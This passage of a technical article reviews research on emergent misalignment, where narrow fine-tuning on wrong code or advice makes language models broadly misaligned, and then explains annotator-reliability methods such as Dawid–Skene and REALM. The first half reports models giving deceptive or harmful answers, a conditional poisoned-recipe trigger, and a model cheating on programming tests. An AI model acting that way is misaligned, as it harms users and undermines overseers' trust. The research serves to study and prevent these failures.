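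Nadaf tested the idea on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he located a small set of directions in the model's activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the share of misaligned responses from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of responses. The blocking result is weaker evidence because blocking also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which left it nothing to generalise.

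One of the original experiments also supports the persona explanation. Training on the same insecure code didn't make the models broadly misaligned when the users in the data asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. A helpful teacher might write that code, so it is little evidence of malice. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave misaligned responses 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class. And in Nadaf's model, the classroom version caused at least as much misalignment as the ordinary insecure code, which the persona explanation doesn't predict.

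The main alternative to the persona explanation is that the changes to the network that help with the narrow task also happen to alter unrelated behaviour, with no character involved. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as contested, partly because each explanation is based on different models and data. The persona explanation has the best experimental support so far, though mostly from two models.

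### How much wrong data it takes

Real datasets mix right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o on mixtures of the two, each with 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure, and the effect was mild.

The toxic persona feature rose much earlier, at 5% wrong data in both subjects, while the misalignment score was still zero. The researchers see this as a possible early warning, but those models passed the behavioural test, so the rise doesn't show that a dataset with 5% errors is dangerous in itself. 25% isn't a safe limit either, because the researchers note that deliberate poisoning of training data has changed models' behaviour with far smaller shares. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced misalignment to individual examples and found that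 it also matters which examples are wrong.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with code, finance, health and legal data, in which between 10% and 90% of the answers were wrong. The paper contradicts itself on the range that matters most to a company buying demonstrations. In the results section, the researchers describe the effect of 10–25% wrong data as insignificant for both skill and moral alignment. In the conclusion, they report a dramatic drop in performance and safety at just 10%. In the abstract, they report that skill falls sharply but alignment doesn't.

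Their description of the graphs agrees best with the results section, since misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and never did for code. But the study is poor evidence for any particular threshold. The point labelled "100% correct" is GPT-4o with no fine-tuning, so readers can't tell from the graphs how much harm came from errors and how much from fine-tuning itself. The researchers also tested at a temperature of zero, where a misaligned answer that the model would otherwise give 20% of the time might never appear. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and benefits if customers believe that bad data is very harmful.

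#### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

Thresholds also depend on how closely the test questions resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat responses instead of secure code. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned responses less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they asked for the answers as Python strings, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned responses 22% of the time.

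The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were normal. A model trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Gaps in expertise also produce errors that cluster in one subject. If these errors had a similar effect, a dataset with sound general advice and bad advice about heart valves might change the model's behaviour only in medical conversations, which a general safety test wouldn't cover. This is only a possibility, because the poisoned recipes were deliberately malicious.

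#### Reversing the effect

Fine-tuning on correct data can quickly reverse most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. (Elsewhere in the paper, they give the number needed as 200 or "a few hundred".) Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. So correct answers in another subject can suppress the broad misalignment without correcting the original mistake.

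On a wider set of tests, some harmful behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a little misalignment remained after they trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good chat responses. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when they asked for the Python format, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%.

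### Mistakes that people really made

These experiments all used deliberately wrong answers. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested flawed text that people had written for ordinary purposes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on three such datasets and compared each with a better counterpart.

| Source | Flawed data | Better data |
|---|---|---|
| Code from public projects | 6,000 functions with security flaws | 6,000 secure functions |
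| Mathematics | 5,039 low-quality answers | 3,516 high-quality answers |
| Questions and answers on many subjects | 1,876 entries with missing context or prohibited content | 6,000 ordinary entries |

Some of the resulting models had moderate or high misalignment scores after only 5 to 10 training steps, but these models had also become incoherent. Among models that gave few incoherent responses, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

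The researchers concluded that this probably wasn't the emergent misalignment they had seen with synthetic data. The toxic persona feature stayed largely inactive, though it had become more active in the synthetic experiments when just 5% of the data was deliberately wrong. The flawed datasets also caused only slightly more misalignment than the better ones, and not consistently. If human errors had made the model adopt a malicious persona, secure code and correct mathematics shouldn't have had nearly the same effect.

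The responses that counted as misaligned were also milder. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, one model trained on ordinary Python functions suggested a polite request, then a "no trespassing" sign, and finally urinating on the lawn each morning to assert dominance. This answer reads more like a lapse in the assistant's usual manner than an attempt to hurt people.

Unfamiliar style may be the cause. After GPT-4o rewrote the responses in four datasets with as few changes as possible, models trained on the new versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. Many of the changes were hard to notice at a glance. Human text differs in many small ways from what GPT-4o would write, and training on it seems to make the model more incoherent and misaligned whether or not the content is right.

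The closest comparison between deliberate and natural errors is in mathematics. Training on GPT-4o's deliberately wrong mathematics caused about as much misalignment as training on its wrong advice in other subjects, while training on people's mathematical mistakes caused almost none in models that stayed coherent. The two mathematics datasets also differed in style and probably in difficulty, so intent may not explain the whole gap.

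#### How far the human data can reassure

The appendix is good evidence that human-written flaws don't usually turn a model malicious, but a limited test of annotator error. Only the mathematics data consists of poor answers to sound questions. The researchers chose the flawed entries in the mixed-subject dataset for problems such as a missing graph, not for wrong answers. The code came without prompts, so GPT-4o wrote them. Incoherence also set in after so few steps that some of the coherent models may not have trained long enough to learn much from the errors.

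The effect also depends on the starting model. The researchers repeated the test on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which already gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, often by recommending suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate, while the model stayed coherent. The additional misaligned responses were mostly of kinds the model had given before, so the human data amplified existing faults rather than creating a new character.

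The researchers don't rule out real emergent misalignment from human data, especially if the data is more clearly malicious or the model hasn't been through reinforcement learning first.

### Why deliberate errors may overstate the risk

When researchers instruct a model to give wrong answers, every answer in the set is wrong and comes from one source with one purpose. Annotators get most prompts right and make mistakes for many different reasons. This difference matters a great deal in the persona explanation, because ordinary mistakes can be made without bad intent.

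The non-specialists in the earlier example answered 1,000 prompts about blood thinners and got 45 of the 50 about mechanical valves wrong. A reckless character explains those 45 answers fairly well, but so does a conscientious person who doesn't know about valves. The other 950 answers distinguish the two. If the conscientious person gets ordinary prompts right 98% of the time and the reckless one 40%, each correct answer favours the conscientious person by a factor of 2.45. After 950 of them, the probability of the reckless character is close to zero. A model trained on this data should learn to sound like a well-meaning person who is wrong about valves. That is bad for patients with mechanical valves, but it is unlikely to change what the model says about unrelated subjects such as bank robbery.

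In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned even though it had no wrong demonstrations to imitate. In its written reasoning, one version referred to itself as having a "bad boy persona". This is evidence against the idea that the deliberately wrong data is dangerous only because the text contains subtle traces of the instruction to be wrong. But the reward favoured wrong answers every time, so this experiment, too, pushed the model in one direction far more consistently than a group of annotators would.

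*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that consistency matters. The researchers tried to predict, before training, which harmful behaviours a dataset would increase. They had a language model inspect the data and rate how coherently and deliberately the data pushes towards each behaviour, as opposed to containing scattered noise. A dataset's highest rating correlated strongly (0.79) with the number of harmful behaviours that increased after fine-tuning.

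The full method combined these ratings with information about the behaviour and the model. On unseen models and datasets, it correctly ranked a case in which a behaviour increased above one in which it didn't about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the harmful examples were again mostly synthetic, and the researchers measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, so the study doesn't show how much ordinary annotator error a model can tolerate.

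#### Consistent slant without errors

A dataset can push a model towards one viewpoint without containing any mistakes. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers. In one version the answers favoured free markets and low public spending, and in another they leaned left. All the answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

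The models' positions moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects that the data didn't cover. The researchers also asked the models open questions about various social groups. None of the original GPT-4.1's responses contained unprompted extreme views, compared with 28% from the model trained on right-leaning economics and 51% from a model trained on 100 answers about music in the voice of a conservative country-music fan. The shifts were weaker when the economics answers used ChatGPT's usual tone, which suggests that the model learned from the voice as well as the arguments.

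For a company collecting demonstrations, this may be a more realistic problem than malice. Annotators who share an outlook, or a guideline that asks for a particular voice, could shift a model's values on subjects the demonstrations don't cover. Disagreement among demonstrators might protect against this, since a dataset with several outlooks is harder to attribute to one character. The researchers didn't test mixtures of opposing answers, but even their "balanced" economics dataset moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, so removing a slant may be harder than it sounds.

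### Stopping before the behaviour spreads

Emergent misalignment doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o by training the model on insecure code, then repeated the experiment on 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained nearly all of them twice, with different random seeds, and compared each result with the same model trained on secure code. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Three others did so once.

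The researchers also saved the models every five steps of the roughly 40-step training. The models usually learned to write insecure code well before their other behaviour changed. In five of the seven affected runs, ending training early (*early stopping*) avoided detectable misalignment while preserving at least 90% of the skill the model was learning. In the other two, it preserved 75% and 87%.

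OpenAI didn't give access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the skill.

Early stopping worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task without doing so. Some of this misalignment is probably just the trained behaviour, because the test included questions about human safety, which a model trained to be reckless with patients would naturally answer badly. Early stopping worked better on a separate test of truthfulness. Seven models became less truthful, and early stopping prevented this in four of the six cases the researchers analysed, with at least 90% of the task still learned.

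A checkpoint counted as safe if the difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant, so small changes could have gone unnoticed. Early stopping is also of limited practical use against annotator error, because here it preserved the model's ability to write insecure code or give reckless advice. A company that had collected bad warfarin advice by accident could stop training early and avoid any wider change in the model's character, but the model would still give most of the bad advice. Unlike the students in the weak-to-strong experiments, a model trained on this data learns the mistakes first.

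### Separating misalignment from lost ability

Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a confused answer can look like a harmful one. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, called EMERGE, measures the two separately. It tests eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, with questions from outside the training subject. Separate tests cover general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. If $r_0$ is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r_1$ how often it does so afterwards, the score is

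$$\Delta = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

The score is the increase in deceptive answers as a share of the largest possible increase. A model whose rate of deceptive answers rises from 60% to 76% scores 0.4.

The study fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Average misalignment scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on the ability tests, so part of its high score may reflect confusion. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability and scored only 0.217, which suggests that lost ability can't fully explain Ministral's score. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

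Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, EMERGE found no clear link between a model's size and its misalignment. The results are compatible because EMERGE's largest model had 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment from insecure code only above 200 billion. EMERGE used one training run per combination, so its rankings could change with another seed.

The benchmark results also show that the usual way of measuring misalignment can miss harmful changes. Averaged over the eight models, the misalignment rate on the original study's eight questions was zero after training on insecure code, and also after training on one set of wrong mathematics answers. Yet the insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, and the wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had found that models that learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on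 the study's main misalignment test, but were more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool they didn't have.

The figure of under 1% for human-written data comes from that same main test, so training on people's mathematical mistakes could have made GPT-4o somewhat more deceptive without raising its score.

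## Estimating the right answer and each annotator's reliability

To remove human mistakes from a dataset, a company first has to find them, usually without an answer key. A common approach is to ask several people about each item and then combine their answers into one label, which is called *aggregation*. The simplest form, a majority vote, gives everyone the same weight, so two people who are guessing can outvote one who knows the answer.

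A *latent-truth model* assumes that each item has one right answer, which nobody has recorded. It estimates these answers and each annotator's reliability together, giving more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. The evidence for such models comes from labels and comparisons, and none of the methods below works directly on free-text demonstrations.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed the standard model for medical records, where the recorded answers can be wrong and nobody knows a patient's true answer. The model has three sets of unknowns:

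- $T_i$, the true class of item $i$, such as "safe" or "unsafe".
- $\pi_t$, the share of all items whose true class is $t$.
- $C^{(j)}$, a *confusion matrix* for each annotator $j$. Its entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $t$.

A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure because it records each type of error separately. For example, it can show that an annotator often calls dangerous responses safe but rarely calls safe ones dangerous.

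Let $y_{ij}$ be annotator $j$'s answer on item $i$, and $A_i$ the set of people who answered that item. The probability of all their answers is

$$P(\{y_{ij}\}) = \sum_t \pi_t \prod_{j \in A_i} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Multiplying the annotators' probabilities assumes that their mistakes are independent once the true class is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and a simplification of reality.

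The true classes would be easy to estimate if we knew the confusion matrices, and the matrices would be easy to estimate if we knew the true classes. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) alternates between the two. The expectation step treats the current matrices as correct and calculates the probability that item $i$ belongs to class $t$:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_{j \in A_i} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_{j \in A_i} C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

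The maximisation step treats those probabilities as correct and updates the matrices and class shares, where $N$ is the number of items:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{i:\,j \in A_i} \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}(y_{ij}=k)}{\sum_{i:\,j \in A_i} \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{it}$$

The first update takes the items that $j$ answered, weights each by the probability that its true class is $t$, and finds the share that $j$ labelled $k$. The procedure usually starts from the annotators' vote shares and stops when the estimates no longer change. The likelihood never falls between rounds, but EM can settle on a local maximum, so researchers often run it from several starting points.

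#### One item, three annotators

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, whatever the true answer. They answer yes, no and no. If the truth is yes, the first annotator is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If the truth is no, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. Then

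$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.8$$

The majority says no, but the model gives yes a probability of 80%. The first annotator's answer multiplies the odds of yes by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, while each of the other answers divides them by only $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. It would take six annotators with 60% accuracy to outweigh the one with 90%.

Labels from an annotator who is nearly always wrong are also informative. If the worker who matched the reference labels on only 9% of Wikipedia comments really is that inaccurate, their "yes" is evidence for "no" by about ten to one.

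#### How agreement reveals accuracy

The example took the accuracies as given. Estimating them without an answer key sounds circular, but the agreement between annotators carries the information. If two annotators with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ make independent mistakes on yes-or-no items, the share $a_{12}$ of items on which they agree satisfies

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

The annotator who is 90% accurate agrees with each of the other two on 58% of items, while those two agree with each other on only 52%. The three agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies, and the solution is 90%, 60% and 60%.

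Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, with every true answer reversed. The researcher can't rule this out from the data, and so has to assume that annotators are mostly right. Starting EM from the vote shares builds in that assumption.

With two annotators, there is only one equation for two unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to labels from just two language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

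### Difficult items and classifiers

Dawid–Skene treats all items of the same class as equally difficult. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty estimate for each item. In their model, known as GLAD, the probability that annotator $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$P(y_{ij} = T_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i > 0$ is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, but only 60% of the time at 0.2. A negative ability describes someone who tends to give the wrong answer. In tests on image labels, GLAD was more accurate than majority voting.

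GLAD's difficulty parameter doesn't account for misconceptions. In the model, everyone's accuracy moves towards 50% as an item gets harder, and an annotator with positive ability never falls below that. If most non-specialists made the same mistake about mechanical valves, GLAD would probably treat their shared answer as correct and the item as easy. Extra parameters also make it less certain that the data have a single best explanation. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that researchers had proved there is one for Dawid–Skene under some conditions, but that it was unclear whether the same holds for models with item difficulty.

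In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) used the content of the items as well as their labels. They trained a classifier to recognise cancer in medical images while estimating the accuracy of the radiologists who had labelled them. The classifier's prediction for an image replaces the fixed class share $\pi_t$ in the expectation step, and the maximisation step then retrains the classifier on the updated probabilities. Because the classifier is trained on all the images, its predictions add evidence to the radiologists' labels, and the method gives less weight to a radiologist whose labels don't fit the pattern in similar images.

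They tested this on 2,115 regions from mammograms with known biopsy results, using simulated radiologists. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen harmless region. With labels from two good radiologists and three poor ones, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.882 when trained on majority-vote labels and 0.915 when trained on the biopsy results. Joint training also scored higher than estimating the labels first and then training the classifier (0.905 against 0.884).

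These simulated radiologists made independent mistakes at fixed rates, which matches the model's assumptions exactly, and the researchers measured the AUC on the training data. A test with four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions is more realistic but small. On held-out lesions, the classifier's AUC was 0.879, compared with 0.828 for majority voting. The estimated labels were barely better than the majority's, with an AUC of 0.944 compared with 0.937.

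### REALM

Ghiasvand and colleagues' REALM applies joint training to a language model. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\tilde y \mid x, j) = \beta_j\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_j}{K}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is annotator $j$'s label, $K$ is the number of options, and $\beta_j$ is the annotator's *expertise*, a number from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If every $\beta_j$ is 1, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

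Differentiating the loss shows how much each label affects the model. REALM multiplies the usual training signal by

$$w = \frac{\beta_j\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)}{\beta_j\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x) + (1-\beta_j)/K}$$

This is the estimated probability that the label came from knowledge rather than a guess. With four options, the weights are as follows.

| Annotator's expertise | Model already gives the label 90% | Model gives the label 5% |
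|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

A trusted annotator can therefore still correct the model, while a surprising label from an untrusted one has almost no effect.

The idea comes from *imitation learning*, in which a system learns sequences of actions from demonstrators. Mark Beliaev, one of REALM's researchers, and others introduced the mixture there in 2022 to learn from demonstrators of unequal skill. They treated each action as a blend of the best choice and a random one. Their demonstrations consisted of actions rather than text.

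#### Tests on real labels

Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Flan-T5 language models on four sets of human labels. The 250-million-parameter version had the following test accuracies after fine-tuning on each method's labels.

| Dataset | Standard, one label per item | REALM, one label per item | Majority vote, all labels | Dawid–Skene, all labels | REALM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
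| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 63.7% | 67.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

On the first three datasets, REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 combinations of dataset, model size and number of labels, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The average gain was 4.2 points with one label per item, where majority voting and Dawid–Skene have nothing to combine, and 1.6 points when the other methods could use all the labels.

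On the Reddit dataset, which served as a control, REALM made almost no difference because the 82 trained raters were about equally reliable.

The labels are real, but the groups of annotators are somewhat artificial. For each dataset, the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels. For personal attacks, for example, they kept 150 of each. An ordinary workforce would probably vary less, so the gains would probably be smaller.

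#### Tests on simulated annotators

The researchers also simulated three annotators on multiple-choice questions. REALM outperformed standard fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, by an average of 5.0 points. In paired tests on 135 of the 162 configurations, it was significantly better in 99 and significantly worse in four.

REALM's largest gain, about 50 points, was on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physics. One simulated annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Guessing would be right half the time, so these two were much worse than random, though Ghiasvand and colleagues call them "near-random". Across all three annotators, 63% of the labels were wrong. Standard fine-tuning learned to choose the wrong answer and scored 26%, while REALM scored 76%. On tests with four options, the wrong labels are spread over three answers, so the right answer is still the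 most common label and standard fine-tuning did much better.

Dawid–Skene failed on PIQA even when all three annotators labelled every question. A 250-million-parameter model trained on the labels it inferred scored 35%, compared with 48% for standard fine-tuning on the same annotations and 65% for REALM. The failure is the mirror-image problem again, because one annotator with 90% accuracy and two with 10% produce the same agreement rates as one with 10% and two with 90%.

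REALM probably avoided the wrong solution because Flan-T5 could already answer some of the questions correctly after pretraining, which raised the estimated expertise of the annotator who gave the same answers. If pretraining had taught the model a misconception that most annotators share, the one specialist who disagreed would appear to be guessing.

In another test, simulated annotators favoured one wrong option over the others, and REALM's advantage stayed about the same. The researchers also tested "systematic" errors, but they gave each annotator a different pattern of mistakes, so they didn't test a misconception that several people share.

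With three annotators, the learned expertise values ranked them correctly on all five datasets. With five or ten, the ranking was close but not always exact. The values are less useful as estimates of accuracy, especially on two-option questions. On PIQA, the annotator who was right 90% of the time had an estimated expertise of only 0.28.

#### Why REALM doesn't cover free text

The term $(1-\beta_j)/K$ needs a fixed list of $K$ options. The warfarin prompt has no such list of possible replies, so there is no uniform random guess to put in the formula. REALM therefore doesn't apply to free-text demonstrations, although Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest that a reference distribution over tokens might replace the random guess.

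Choosing that distribution would be difficult. If it described random words, every fluent response would count as expert, including the three that wrongly reassured the user about stopping warfarin. To distinguish those three from expert responses, the reference distribution would have to describe plausible bad advice.

REALM also gives each annotator one expertise value per dataset. Demonstrator 10 knew about blood thinners in general but not about mechanical valves, and a single value would average the two. In *Modeling annotator expertise*, Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010) had already proposed a model in which expertise varies with the item. Ghiasvand and colleagues leave item-dependent expertise to future work.

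### Reliability in preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to comparisons. Each annotator's vote becomes one of three labels: first response better, second response better, or tie. The model estimates the hidden preference for each pair and a reliability score for each annotator, which is the average of the diagonal entries in that person's confusion matrix. The method, *reliability-guided preference optimisation* (RGPO), drops pairs whose most likely hidden label is a tie.

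RGPO then gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Let $P$ be the reliability-weighted share of votes for the first response, leaving out ties, and $H(P)$ the entropy of the split in bits, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. The weight on the pair is

$$\tilde s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\left(\frac{1-H(P)}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how sharply agreement matters. With $\lambda = 1$ and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split has 0.51. Contested pairs that survive the first step therefore still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones. When the researchers used $1-H(P)$ directly, which almost removes a 3–2 split, the results were worse.

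They tested RGPO with three preference-training methods: DPO, SimPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. The data included MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained models' win rates against an older GPT-4 model changed as follows.

| Method | Llama 3 without RGPO | Llama 3 with RGPO | Qwen 2.5 without RGPO | Qwen 2.5 with RGPO |
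|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |

Two of the six results are slightly worse with RGPO. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, win rates adjusted for response length rose in all six cases, by 0.9 to 7.0 points.

Part of the improvement may come from discarding contested pairs rather than from identifying reliable annotators. A simple vote produced ties on 12% of the MultiPref pairs, while RGPO produced ties on 29%. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence, instead of using RGPO, raised DPO's Arena-Hard score for Llama 3 to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's.

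The results on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, raise the same doubt. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone in the same position on the list as one annotator. RGPO still helped in most cases. They argue that the six positions differ systematically in how they score, but a reliability estimate for a position doesn't measure the reliability of any one person.

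Huang and colleagues also state that their scores account for difficulty, so that people who judge many ambiguous pairs aren't scored lower for it. Their equations don't seem to support this, because Dawid–Skene has no term for how hard a pair is to judge. An annotator who received the most contested pairs could well end up with a lower score.

### When annotators share a mistake

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that, under Dawid–Skene's assumptions, the error rate of the estimated labels shrinks exponentially with the number of annotators. According to the paper, however, the method is sensitive to wrong assumptions, and majority voting is more robust.

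A small change to the three-annotator example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the two 60% annotators follow the same misleading guideline and agree with each other on every item, while each still agrees with the 90% annotator on 58% of items. The agreement formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for each of the pair and 58% for the best annotator. The estimated labels match the pair's answers on every item, so only 60% are right.

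Demonstrators 7, 8 and 9 shared an error of this kind after reading the company's request for a reassuring tone. If the company turned the ten warfarin responses into labels, the agreement among these three would look like evidence of skill. Hiring more people under the same guideline would increase confidence in the estimates without making them more accurate.

Annotators' answers can also be correlated for harmless reasons. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption isn't true in general, because nearly every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer. Their agreement is correct in that case, but it can make the radiologists look better than they are on difficult images. A developer can't tell an easy item from a shared misconception by agreement alone, and so needs some answers from outside the group, such as ones that specialists have already checked.

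### When there are too few labels

Even if mistakes are independent, estimating reliability requires annotators to label many of the same items. In the original three-annotator example, the difference between 58% and 52% agreement identifies the best annotator. With 100 shared items, each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so chance could easily hide or reverse the difference.

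A full confusion matrix needs still more data. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) shows that with $K$ possible labels, it has $K(K-1)$ free values per annotator, compared with one in the simplest version of the model. With three possible labels, MultiPref's 227 annotators require 1,362 values. Most of these annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of the low scorers had labelled very few comparisons, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability.

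Raykar and colleagues reduce this problem with a *prior*, a starting estimate that counts as several earlier answers. If the prior counts as seven right answers and three wrong ones, someone who then gets three out of three right has an estimated accuracy of 10/13, or 77%, instead of 100%. The prior matters less as the person labels more items.

Sparse data can still be useful if enough people answer each item. In one of Raykar and colleagues' tests, 164 online workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each of the 800 items had ten labels, so 94% of the possible answers were missing. EM still recovered the right answers more accurately than majority voting. Most demonstration datasets are much sparser, with a single response per prompt and often no record of who wrote it.

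### When there is no single right answer

Suppose 60% of people would keep pressing the friend to take her warfarin and 40% would leave the decision to her. Two careful people chosen at random would then agree 52% of the time, because $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Two annotators who are each right 60% of the time on factual questions also agree 52% of the time. A latent-truth model attributes the disagreement to annotator error in both cases.

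Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, avoid this assumption for comparisons. In their model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. A careful annotator prefers the first response with probability $p$, the share of the whole population that prefers it. If the annotator is careful a fraction $\eta$ of the time, then

$$P(\text{prefers the first}) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

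This has the same form as REALM with two options, but $p$ describes a range of opinion instead of a right answer. A fully careful annotator can therefore disagree with an expert often. The researchers propose monitoring annotators for self-consistency instead of relying only on an expert's answers.

#### Dawid–Skene on safety ratings

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how Dawid–Skene affects a spread of opinion using DICES, a Google dataset in which many people rated the same chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. DICES-990 has at least 58 ratings for each of its 990 conversations, and DICES-350 has at least 104 for each of its 350.

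Kohli sampled 3, 5, 10 or 20 ratings per conversation and used them to estimate what share of all the raters gave each answer. One estimate was the share among the sampled raters, and the other was the class probabilities from Dawid–Skene. Either could serve as a soft label, a training target that gives each answer a share. The table shows each estimate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full set of ratings, where lower is better.

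| Ratings per conversation | DICES-990, raw shares | DICES-990, Dawid–Skene | DICES-350, raw shares | DICES-350, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.19 | 2.92 | 2.23 | 5.04 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 2.96 | 1.12 | 4.93 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.72 | 0.32 | 4.29 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 2.62 | 0.06 | 3.23 |

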